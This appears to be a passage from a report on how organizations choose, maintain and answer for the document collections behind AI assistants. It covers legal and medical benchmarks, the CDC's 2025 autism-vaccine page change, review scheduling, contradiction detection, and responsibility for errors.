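By 2025 general chatbots had caught up with at least the smaller legal tools on accuracy. *VLAIR* (2025), from the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three specialist tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist tools were 78 to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate.

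The legal databases improved citations, with the specialist tools scoring six points higher on average than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT, which could search the open web, scored higher on citations only for questions that needed the most recent guidance. The curated sources seem to have made answers easier to rely on in court, but not more often correct. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark and that Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication.

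In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two leaders on a harder task, comparing laws across all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state has a certain program. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw often reported laws that did not exist, and Lexis+ AI found only 29% of those that did. The comparison was a little unfair to Westlaw because the researchers had to cut the explanations accompanying the questions to fit its 300-character limit.

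The same researchers scored STARA, a tool that some of them helped develop, at 83%. They then checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes and found that many were correct answers missing from the answer key, which US Labor Department attorneys spend more than six months a year compiling. For example, the key listed ten states with programs or laws to help unemployed people start businesses, and STARA found five more. After corrections its score rose to 92%, so about half of its apparent errors were errors in the key. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so those tools may also have lost marks for correct answers.

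The text of a law is about as authoritative as a source can be, since it is the rule. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that answered 317 questions using either the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or a French-language civil code. The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, still included at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half of their answers.

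These figures sound worse than they are because GPT-5's GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of the claims failed. When GPT-5 searched by meaning instead of keywords, the share of GDPR answers with a failed claim rose to 36%, although the law was the same.

### When the right source is missing

A vetted corpus may not contain the answer to a question, but the nearest passage in it will still be genuine. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the answer is missing. Each question quoted a court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five statements described the earlier case's *holding*, the legal point the court had decided. A sixth option was "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

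Six language models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86% of those questions. The most cautious system, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose one in 30%. It also declined to choose in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, while no language model declined in more than 8%. Demir used mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may do better.

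A system that accepted an answer only when a language model and a decision model agreed made half as many wrong citations as the best language model. This seems a sensible design for law, because a lawyer may file a wrong answer, while getting no answer loses them some time.

Lawyers do file such answers. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support. The tracker doesn't show how many of these came from specialist tools. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

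Alexander (2026), a Thomson Reuters vice president, concedes in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that such a citation can be more dangerous than an invented case, because anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. He also reports that attorneys preferred the newest Thomson Reuters assistant's answer to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks, and he attributes this result to content that the company's editors maintain. The company designed the test and sells the product, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

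The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a genuine citation is not enough, because a source supports a legal claim only for a certain jurisdiction, date and court. A retailer could likewise check whether the rule cited in an answer covers the customer's purchase.

### Cancer pages and medical libraries

The clearest evidence for vetted sources comes from a Japanese study, *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025). The researchers built chatbots to answer 62 questions about cancer. Some used only the public information pages of Japan's National Cancer Center, some used Google results, and some used no documents. The Center's pages covered half of the questions. The researchers instructed every chatbot to say when it did not have an answer.

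| Chatbot | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Answers with errors | Other questions answered (of 31) | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the center's pages | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 with the center's pages | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with Google | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 with Google | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |

Without documents, both models answered every question, and about 40% of their answers were wrong or unfounded. With the center's pages, they made almost no errors, partly because they answered fewer questions. When a patient asked which hospital in a district of Sapporo treated bile duct cancer, one model replied only that the text did not contain this information. The GPT-3.5 version was more helpful and referred the patient to a cancer support center.

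A cancer patient is usually better off with no answer than with a false one. But a patient who gets no answer may turn to a search engine, and the Google chatbots were wrong in 17 of the 38 answers they gave to questions the pages did not cover. The study is small and uses old models, and the researchers who judged the answers worked for the center that publishes the pages.

A larger medical collection works less well if the search can't find the right passage. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge answers to 200 patient and exam-style questions. The system fetched 16 passages per question from a mixed medical corpus. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages.

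The passages made the answers slightly worse. The experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's answers as factual without them and 62% with them. The models also left out information that they had included when working alone, especially when the passages did not contain it, so even true passages can make an answer less complete.

Kim and colleagues then improved the search and filtered out irrelevant passages, which made all nine models they tested more accurate than they were with ordinary retrieval. But the two strongest models did no better than they had without any documents. Their training data may already cover much of what a medical library contains, though it can't include a hospital's own procedures or a guideline issued last week.

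Documents can still help by showing where a claim comes from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* found that a specialist knowledge base improved the quality scores of GPT-4o's patient information mainly through better source attribution. Vals AI found a similar pattern in law, where databases improved citations more than accuracy.

The newest large comparison of a specialist tool with models that search the open web is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. They preferred OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on every measure. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy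 and by 39 on the quality of its sources.

This result has several limitations. OpenEvidence ran the survey using questions from its own users. On questions from HealthBench, a separate test set, its lead on accuracy fell to 14 points. The company invited 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% finished. They took a median of about two minutes per comparison, too little time to look up many facts, and in the main analysis they rated the quality of sources without seeing the citations. Physicians who did see the citations gave similar ratings.

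Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result, in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general models above specialist tools, including OpenEvidence. The questions came from users of a ChatGPT system. In each study, the kind of tool whose users supplied the questions did better. Neither study isolates the effect of the sources, because the products also differ in how their makers tuned them.

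### Sound collections, unsound studies

An expert who approves a collection rarely checks each study in it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, that most retrieval methods assume their sources are reliable, although even PubMed, the main database of medical papers, contains fraudulent papers. A journal may take years to retract such a paper, and AI tools can keep repeating its claims afterwards.

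Guidelines written by expert panels reduce this risk because the panel weighs many studies against each other. But they go out of date when new evidence appears, and they repeat any flaws in those studies that the panel missed. Vetting therefore removes most crude source errors, such as an invented disease from a blog, but leaves subtler ones in place with an expert's approval.

### When the authority changes its mind

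A hospital choosing sources for an assistant in early 2025 might well have included the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose page on autism and vaccines stated that studies had found no link between the two. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* reports that the agency changed the page on 19 November 2025 to describe the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes the new claim that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism.

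No new evidence justified the change to the CDC page. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children, of whom about 6,500 developed autism. The revised page did not cite this study, which found that children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not.

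A spokesman for the health department, which oversees the CDC, defended the new text, telling CBS News that studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations". This is true only in the sense that no study can rule out an effect too small to detect, and by that standard nobody could say of any medicine that it doesn't cause autism.

Other authorities disagreed openly. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the American Academy of Pediatrics' infectious disease committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he did not know whether people could still trust the CDC. Officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii rejected the new claims, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change With False Information* (2025).

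The page also contradicted itself. KFF Health News reported that the page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk leading to a notice explaining why it was still there. Senator Bill Cassidy had said that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., agreed not to remove such statements. Software that cuts pages into chunks could easily separate the heading from the notice, so two customers of the same assistant might get opposite answers from one page.

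An assistant that had last copied the page on 18 November would have kept giving the right answer. One that updated its copy nightly would have switched to the wrong answer within a day, while citing its source accurately. Up-to-date copies and a preference for official sources would have kept the retailer from relying on its old handbook, but here they would have made the answer worse.

The two cases differ because the retailer decides its own return period, whereas the CDC cannot decide whether vaccines cause autism. Designating a source works well when the source makes the rule, as a legislature does. On a question of fact, the designation only records whom the organization trusted when it made the choice. The retailer faces such questions too. Its legal department can decide how long a customer has to return a kettle, but a product page that says the kettle's lining is safe can be wrong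 even if the department approved it.

No published test seems to have compared chatbots' answers on vaccines and autism before and after the CDC's change. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports an audit from nine months before the change, in which two experts rated five chatbots' answers on vaccines, cancer and other topics and found 49.6% problematic. The audit therefore can't show the change's effect, and companies have since replaced the models.

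### Who should choose the sources?

Official bodies are the obvious candidates for vetted sources. They have a legal mandate, their decisions are public, and everyone who uses them gets the same answer. But giving everyone the same answer is a weakness when the body is wrong, because a government can change one page and so change the answers of every assistant that relies on it. Officials also make honest mistakes, as the gaps in the Labor Department's list show.

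Professional societies are harder for a government to redirect, and after the CDC's change many doctors would rather have trusted the pediatricians. But a society represents its members, who may earn their living from the treatments it recommends. Societies can also disagree, and then someone has to choose among them.

AI providers already make this choice whenever their chatbots search the web and decide which results to use. They can respond faster than a committee, and they see questions from every field. The main objection is that a few companies would decide what a large part of the public reads, by criteria that outsiders can't inspect. Legal publishers' AI tools have already proved hard to inspect. Magesh and colleagues found little technical documentation of how the tools worked, and Thomson Reuters refused them access to one tool three times before they first published their results.

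The organization that deploys an assistant knows its users and can be held responsible for the sources it chooses. Only it can sensibly choose the sources for its own rules, but it may lack the expertise to choose sources for facts, or have a stake in the answer. A clinic that sells a treatment, for example, could include only genuine, peer-reviewed studies that favor the treatment, and every citation would pass a check.

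Showing several sources side by side avoids naming a single authority, and it would have exposed the CDC's change at once, because the pediatricians' page still gave the old answer. But it can make a settled question look open. A parent who sees the CDC's page beside the Danish study may conclude that experts are evenly divided, and she asked the assistant because she could not judge the evidence herself. A model's summary of the sources may not help her either, since Schuster and colleagues found that models generally favor claims attributed to governments.

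For questions of fact, the most defensible arrangement is probably for the deployer to publicly name several independent bodies in advance and have a qualified person decide what the assistant should answer when those bodies disagree. The objection is the cost of having someone with medical training available on the day a page changes. Hospitals employ such people. A small company that sells a health app may not, and it would do better to refer the question to a doctor than to let the assistant choose between the sources.

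## How can an organization keep its corpus correct?

Once an organization has chosen its sources, it must keep them correct as the rules change. A workable procedure has seven steps: admit documents deliberately, record what each rule covers, settle which source prevails, remove superseded text, test the answers, log the versions behind them, and give people a way to report mistakes. Government agencies, companies and a scientific archive already do parts of this, and experiments support some of the steps, but nobody seems to have tested all seven together.

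### Choosing and recording documents

The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, answers only from guidance on the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team uses metadata (descriptive fields such as type and date) to favor authoritative, current pages, and leaves out any with personal information. The whole site has over 700,000 pages, according to the agency's archived *GOV.UK Chat*. The launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), gives 80,000 pages of guidance, while the engineering post published a day later gives "hundreds of thousands". The two posts may count different things, but an organization needs one consistent count to plan a review of its corpus.

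An organization that admits too much material to its corpus has to fix the resulting problems later. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of 3D structures of proteins and other large molecules, runs an assistant for researchers who submit data. Chithari, Young and colleagues (2026), in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, explain that its corpus includes internal staff documents because they contain useful context. Early versions used internal jargon in answers, so the team now instructs the model to avoid eleven kinds of content, including staff names. Keeping passages with such content out of the index would be safer than relying on the model not to repeat it.

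At the retailer, this step would have made somebody ask who was responsible for the handbook before the AI team indexed it. The team can also index only part of a file, such as the chapter on gift receipts, and leave out the chapter on return periods. EDUCAUSE expects many universities to find their documentation outdated or incomplete when they review it, so the first pass will probably be the slowest.

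Each rule admitted to the corpus needs its own record, because rules in the same file change at different times.

| Field | Old return rule | New return rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Handbook, three places | Returns page |
| Owner | Policy author | Policy author |
| Scope | Goods sold up to 28 February | Goods sold from 1 March |
| Valid from | Not recorded | 1 March |
| Replaces | Nothing | The old return rule |
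| Next review | None | 1 June |
| Leaves the index | 30 April | When another rule replaces it |

The organization can remove the old rule on 30 April, the day after the toaster buyer's period ends. The "replaces" field is the most useful, because filling it in on 1 March would have required the policy author to find out where the old rule appeared, and that search would have led to the handbook. A stated end date also helps the model. Ahmed and colleagues found that large models used an old document correctly almost every time when its end date was stated.

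### Precedence and removal

A precedence rule determines which document staff and software should follow when two still conflict. The retailer's rule could be: "For return periods, the returns page overrides every other document. The handbook applies only where the page has no rule." This keeps the gift-receipt advice available, but the page must give both return periods.

GOV.UK Chat uses a softer version. The team reviewed every type of document on the site and worked with content designers to give each type a weight, which moves more current and relevant pages up the search results. Weighting doesn't exclude outdated pages, so one that closely matches the query can still rank first. For a matter with one clear owner, such as a return period, a strict rule is better.

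Software can apply a strict rule automatically if the facts are simple enough. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a newer one contradicts it. When the model had to answer, it gave the superseded value 15 to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and almost never with Yadav's system, which Yadav's company sells. At the retailer, the system would retire the 60-day rule, which the toaster buyer still needs, unless a person had defined the two return periods as separate facts.

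The organization then has to remove superseded text from its index. *StaleBench* compared two ways of managing an agent's memory, one of which kept every old fact. Both returned the same top search result for every test question, but when the statements had no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed between the two by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another, presumably because of the old versions further down the list. A team that checks only the top result would miss this problem.

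The Protein Data Bank's software computes a fingerprint of each file, a string of characters that changes whenever the file does. If it finds a new, altered or deleted file, it rebuilds the whole index beside the old one and then switches to the new one. The rebuild takes under two minutes for 183 passages, and an optional job can check for changes every 15 minutes. On 24 April, such a check would have detected that the content team had deleted the retailer's old PDF, and the rebuild would have removed the three leftover chunks. On 1 March it would not have triggered a rebuild, because nobody had changed the file.

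*Caches*, which store earlier answers or search results for reuse, also need clearing. If the assistant keeps answers for a week, a customer could get the 60-day answer until 1 May, even though the index was corrected on 24 April.

### Tests, logs and corrections

OpenAI has an internal assistant that answers employees' questions from the company's databases. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how the company tests it. For each important question, someone writes a database query by hand that gives the correct result. Software compares the assistant's query and result with the approved ones, continuously during development and again on the live system.

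The retailer needs the same thing in plain language. The policy author should approve answers for the kettle buyer, the toaster buyer and a customer with a gift receipt, and approve them again whenever a rule changes. The AI team should ask each question in several wordings. If the handbook decides 40% of the answers about returns, and errors are independent across wordings, ten versions of the kettle question would all come back correct only about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). Asking those ten questions before the assistant opened on 10 March would almost certainly have exposed an error that a reviewer reading random answers could miss for days.

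The approved answers used in testing have to come from the owner, not the corpus. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and many of those they mark inaccurate cover only part of the question. But the team checks facts against GOV.UK itself, so the figure doesn't count errors in GOV.UK's own content.

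The next step is to log the documents each search returns, because repeating the search later may not show what the model saw. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 questions 20 times each over 1,060 invented documents. A common kind of search by meaning, which saves time by checking only likely matches, returned varying documents for 40 of the 50 questions. Two runs of the same question had on average 61% of their documents in common. The test used a fast, rough setting and rebuilt the index in a different order between runs, so a more careful system would vary less. A keyword search gave the same results every time.

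The log should therefore record the question, the time, and the version of every passage the model received. The retailer could also use this log to list the wrong answers it needs to correct.

The last step is to give users a way to correct errors. Users of the Protein Data Bank's assistant can rate and comment on answers, and a weekly job exports the feedback for review. The export includes the number of sources cited but apparently not which ones, so a reviewer has to find the faulty document another way. OpenAI's assistant is faster because it offers to save a user's correction immediately, either for that user or for everyone. This suits a company of analysts who know their data. At the retailer, a store clerk who learned the old rule could "correct" the assistant back to 60 days for every customer, so corrections there should go to the owner.

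A deadline should have two parts, since taking a passage out of use is easier than deciding what it should say. The AI team could suspend a disputed passage within one day, and the policy author could rule on it within five. At the retailer's earlier rate of 24 wrong answers a day, suspending the handbook passage after one day would limit further wrong answers to 24, compared with 120 if it stayed in use until the author ruled after five days.

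### How often to review

Reports and tests will miss some errors, so owners also need to reread their documents from time to time. Suppose a document is correct just after a review and then has a constant chance of becoming wrong, at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that it is still correct after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), so the chance that it is wrong is 1 − exp(−*rt*). If reviews are *T* years apart, averaging this over the whole interval gives:

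**Average share out of date = 1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)**

At *r* = 0.5, a document becomes wrong about once every two years. The formula then gives 21% for yearly review and 6% for quarterly review.

| Rate of change | Yearly review | Quarterly review | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 (once in ten years) | 5% | 1% | 0.4% |
| r = 0.5 (once in two years) | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| r = 2 (twice a year) | 57% | 21% | 8% |

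An organization can estimate *r* from its first yearly review. If 39 of 100 documents that were correct a year ago are now wrong, *r* is about 0.5.

The formula assumes that errors arise at random, that documents go wrong independently, and that a reviewer finds and fixes every error at once. All three assumptions are doubtful. Rules tend to change together, on a date such as 1 March or the start of a tax year. Reviewers also miss errors. If they overlook one in five, the share of documents that are out of date under quarterly review rises from 6% to about 9%.

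The calculation also treats a page that thousands of people rely on like one that nobody reads. To include use, let *n* be the number of answers a year that draw on a document, *c* the average cost of a wrong answer and *k* the cost of one review. When *rT* is small, the share out of date is roughly *rT*/2, so the yearly cost of reviews and wrong answers together is:

**Cost = k/T + n × c × rT/2**

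The cost is lowest when the interval is:

**T = √(2k / (n × c × r))**

Suppose a review costs $20 (about half an hour of someone's time), *r* is 0.5, and a wrong answer costs $1 on average. A page used in 10,000 answers a year then needs a review about every 33 days, and a page used in 100 answers a year needs one about every 11 months. A page used a hundred times as often needs ten times as many reviews. A safety leaflet used in only 100 answers a year also needs a review about every 33 days if each wrong answer would cost $100. The dollar figures are guesses, and nobody can put an exact price on an injury, but even rough guesses give a better schedule than one review date for every page.

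Any review schedule can leave an outdated rule in place between reviews. If the retailer reviewed its handbook every January, the old rule would have stayed in it for ten months. Changing a rule should trigger an immediate review of every document linked to it, which is possible only if someone has recorded the links. Scheduled reviews are still useful for catching changes that nobody announced.

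### What the 2026 proposals add

Several proposals from 2026 would build this kind of procedure into software. The most detailed is ContextNest, by Sulpovar and colleagues, a layer beneath the search that controls which documents the search may use. Every document is either a draft or published, and only published ones can reach a model. Each document has a steward, assigned to the document itself, its folder or its tag, or to the whole collection if none of those has one. In strict mode, someone other than the author must approve a new version.

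ContextNest also makes tampering visible. It computes a fingerprint for each version from the version before it:

**Fingerprint of version n = SHA-256(fingerprint of version n−1 : fingerprint of the text : version number : editor : time)**

SHA-256 is a standard function that gives a completely different result if any part of its input changes. Altering an old version, or its date or author, therefore breaks the match for that version and every later one. An editor with full access could still rewrite the whole chain, so the software keeps a second log of the entire collection to check the chain against.

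Sulpovar and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that the software keeps outdated versions away from the model. They wrote outdated versions of six documents in a small invented collection and asked 30 questions on which the old and new versions disagreed. ContextNest, which selected documents by tag, answered 29 correctly. A keyword search over everything, including old versions, answered 28, and a keyword search over published documents only, which excluded the old versions, did worst with 27. In an earlier ten-question test without outdated versions, the keyword search answered nine correctly and ContextNest eight.

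In one of the failures, the model was asked which error format the company's interfaces use and confidently gave the archived answer, the kind of error the software is meant to prevent. Another was an ordinary failed search, which the tags avoided by leading straight to the right document. A customer asking about a kettle supplies no tags, so something would have to choose them. The researchers have scheduled tests of tampering and of a collection that changes daily, but have not yet run them. The first author's company develops the software.

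Like a filter by version, ContextNest would not have prevented the retailer's error by itself. It would have kept a record of who approved the handbook, but nothing linked the returns page to the handbook's old rule. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and list a steward who approves misinformation among the problems they leave to others.

AGL-1, Sure's design for governing company AI, is broader and less tested. It covers seven areas: document access, policy enforcement, provenance, AI memory, knowledge integrity, agent control, and monitoring. The integrity area deals with stale, conflicting and superseded documents, and requires a freshness date, a conflict flag and a link from each replaced document to its successor. Sure's timetable calls for an inventory of AI systems and their owners within 30 days, access controls by day 60, records of the sources behind answers by day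 90, and rules for memory and agents by day 180.

Sure describes AGL-1 as a reference model, not an "empirical benchmark", and reports no trial of it. The timetable has no stage for finding outdated documents, although inventories and source records would help. Sure suggests likely owners for six capabilities, from access to monitoring, but names none for the integrity of knowledge. A company that followed the plan closely could reach day 180 with well-controlled agents but the old handbook still in its index.

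### What upkeep costs the operators

Companies are most likely to object that stewardship does not scale. A corpus can grow by thousands of documents overnight when somebody connects a shared drive, but the number of people who know the rules stays the same. At half an hour per review, reviewing 300 policy documents every quarter takes 600 hours a year, a little over a third of a full-time job. Reviewing 80,000 pages of guidance once a year would take 40,000 hours, the work of about 25 people.

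Published accounts cover how these systems are built in more detail than what they cost to run. According to VentureBeat, two engineers built OpenAI's data assistant, which serves 4,000 employees. That count leaves out the people who write the descriptions of the data. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* explains that table owners write notes on what the data mean and where they are misleading.

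Much of the remaining work is automatic. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. Every night its coding agent, Codex, reads the programs that produce the tables and records what each table contains, how fresh it is and who owns it. Because the description comes from the program, nobody has to remember to update it. ByteByteGo puts the work at 5 to 10 minutes per table, in batches of 100 to 200. At one batch a night, covering all 70,000 datasets would take one to two years, which may be why the job concentrates on popular and important tables.

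The retailer could store the two return periods and their dates in the software that accepts or refuses returns. The assistant could then look up the rule there, and the prose copies would matter much less. This would take some programming, and it would not help with rules that need judgment, such as one that depends on whether a kettle counts as damaged.

In 2025 the Protein Data Bank's American branch received about 19,000 messages on 8,000 submissions, and answering them was among its expert staff's most time-consuming daily tasks. Chithari and colleagues hope that an AI assistant will take over the routine questions, but they report only a preliminary internal evaluation, with no accuracy figure or measure of time saved. Testing turned up outdated source documents, including dead web addresses, so building the assistant also improved the documentation for people who never use it.

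GOV.UK Chat gives the best idea of how much work it takes to check answers. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in the first pilot and reviewed 1,338 answers in the second. At an assumed five minutes each, that is about 200 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. The team does not patch individual answers, because a fix for one question might not work for the many others on a site that size. If a page is wrong, the sensible fix is to correct it, which is the job of the department that wrote it.

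The scaling objection therefore holds against reviewing everything equally, but it is much weaker against reviewing what people use. The log from the earlier step shows which passages the search fetches. The retailer can remove most passages that the search hasn't fetched in a year, but it should keep rarely used ones that are very important, such as product recall notices.

### Can models find the contradictions?

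Software can also help by comparing documents with each other, but the number of comparisons can be large. *CLASH* tested a method on a local government's personnel policies, whose 1,755 clauses make over 1.5 million possible pairs. The method adds a sentence of context to each clause, then searches for the 25 clauses most likely to conflict with it. To improve this search, a model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and the software looks for text resembling it. This left about 31,000 pairs, which a small model cut to 490. A stronger model then judged each of these with the five clauses before and after it. GPT-5.1 took 73 seconds to judge all 490.

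These policies contained 100 planted contradictions, and GPT-5.1 found 76 of them with 5 false alarms. In a university's regulations it found 43 of 50 with 6 false alarms. When it saw the clauses without the surrounding text, it raised 29 false alarms on each set, often because it mistook an exception for a contradiction. Giving the model search tools made its verdicts worse, partly because it found unrelated text that seemed to explain the conflict away. Giving a model a whole document and asking for contradictions produced seven or eight false alarms for every real contradiction it found.

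Contradictions between documents were harder to find than those within one. In the local government's policies, the models found 82 to 94% of the planted conflicts inside a single document but only 55 to 59% of those between two documents. The retailer's conflict is between two documents, though a direct conflict between 60 and 30 days is easier to find than many of the test cases.

The method also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three at the university and two in the US Defense Department's civilian personnel rules. For example, one university policy requires staff to report discrimination on one form, and another requires a differently named form for the same report. Four models voted on each candidate before a person checked it against the original documents. An organization could realistically divide the work this way, but the five finds don't show how many contradictions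 the method missed.

Larger collections probably have many more conflicts. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimated that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia, or millions of statements, conflict with something else there. Its detection system made systematic errors, but people found substantially more inconsistencies with it than without it.

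The retailer could run such a check whenever a document changes, comparing only the new clauses with their nearest neighbors. On 1 March it might well have paired the returns page with the handbook. The check could not have determined which one was right, so the retailer would have to send the result to the policy author, with a deadline. It also can't detect a mistake that every document shares. If the content team had forgotten to update the returns page, both documents would have listed 60 days, and the check would have found no conflict.

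## Who inside the organization should answer for errors?

Software that flags a conflict between two documents helps only if somebody is responsible for acting on it. Suppose the retailer's managers meet a few days after withdrawing the old handbook to decide who was at fault. The policy author changed the rule properly. The content team updated the returns page on time. The AI team indexed a folder that the stores were still using, and the supplier's software repeated the handbook accurately. A support agent who told another customer "60 days" read the assistant's answer from her screen. Each did more or less what the job required, but the assistant still gave about 1,080 wrong answers.

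### The problem of many hands

So many people contribute to what a large organization does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why blaming individuals and blaming the organization as a whole both work badly. An organization that blames individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a senior person "take responsibility" without consequences. If only the organization is blamed, every member is equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did.

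Thompson still thinks individuals can be responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it, and if she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. But ignorance does not excuse an official who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee the specific one. By this test, not knowing about the old return rule doesn't excuse the AI team, because anyone who indexes a folder of old PDFs should expect some to be out of date.

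Thompson's remedy is to name particular people in advance to watch how the organization works and to fix the weaknesses they see, or recommend fixes. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the failure. These overseers should be independent and should also know the organization well. Thompson admits that the two requirements conflict, because people often learn how a place really works from friends inside it. He also thinks that organizations need new offices for this work, and that adding a line to existing job descriptions is not enough. New offices seem excessive for a retailer with a few hundred policy documents, though not for a government.

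### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply?

Another approach holds that a loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party able to prevent it at the lowest cost. Manta's *Best Cost Avoider* traces this principle to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) asked which party could best weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and then act on the result.

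The table applies the principle to the retailer, with invented costs at $40 an hour.

| Who | What would have prevented the wrong answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy author | Search the shared drive for "60 days" on 1 March | Half an hour, $20 |
| AI team | Ask ten test questions before opening and get the answers approved | Two hours, $80 |
| Supplier | Build a check for conflicting rules into the software | $20,000 once, for all clients |
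| Customers or support agents | Check every answer about returns against the returns page | 2,700 checks of five minutes, $9,000 |

The last row covers all 2,700 answers given about returns during the 45 days, because nobody reading them could tell which were wrong. The policy author is the cheapest option. The supplier's check is expensive in total, but if the supplier has 1,000 clients, it costs each of them $20, the same as the author's search. The retailer would still have to decide which rule was right.

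The principle is about efficiency, so it can place a loss on someone who did nothing wrong. Here that would be the policy author, who changed the rule properly.

### Five candidates

The unit that writes a document has the authority to say what the rule is, and it learns of changes first. However, it can't see the index and doesn't control how software splits its text. If a legal department had to answer for every error in answers based on its documents, the safest choice would be to withhold them.

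The team that runs the AI system chose the folder, the search settings and the model, and it holds the logs. Nobody else inside the company can trace the whole path from document to answer. But the team doesn't know whether 60 or 30 days is right. If it were responsible for the content, it might start making decisions that belong to others, such as deleting the 60-day rule that the toaster buyer still needs.

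A single named executive is the simplest choice for customers, and she can give orders to both the legal department and the AI team. But she may apologize for a sentence in a handbook she has never read, and nothing may change as a result. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for things she controls, such as whether every document had an owner and whether anyone tested the assistant before it launched.

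The case for blaming the supplier is strongest when the fault is in the software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. If a product leaves chunks of deleted files in the index, one fix by the supplier helps every client. But a supplier can't know a shop's return period, and a retailer that could blame its supplier for everything would have little reason to check its own documents. *Governing AI Agents* similarly warns that if companies bore less liability for more autonomous AI agents, they could escape it by failing to control them.

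The employee who relies on an AI system's answer is often the last person who can stop it if it is wrong. An employer can reasonably expect a support agent to question an answer that contradicts her training. But she may handle dozens of inquiries a day, and when the error comes from the source, the passage on her screen will match the answer, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes people who take the blame for failures in automated systems they had little control over, and so protect the system's reputation. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the remaining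 pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the plant's managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks.

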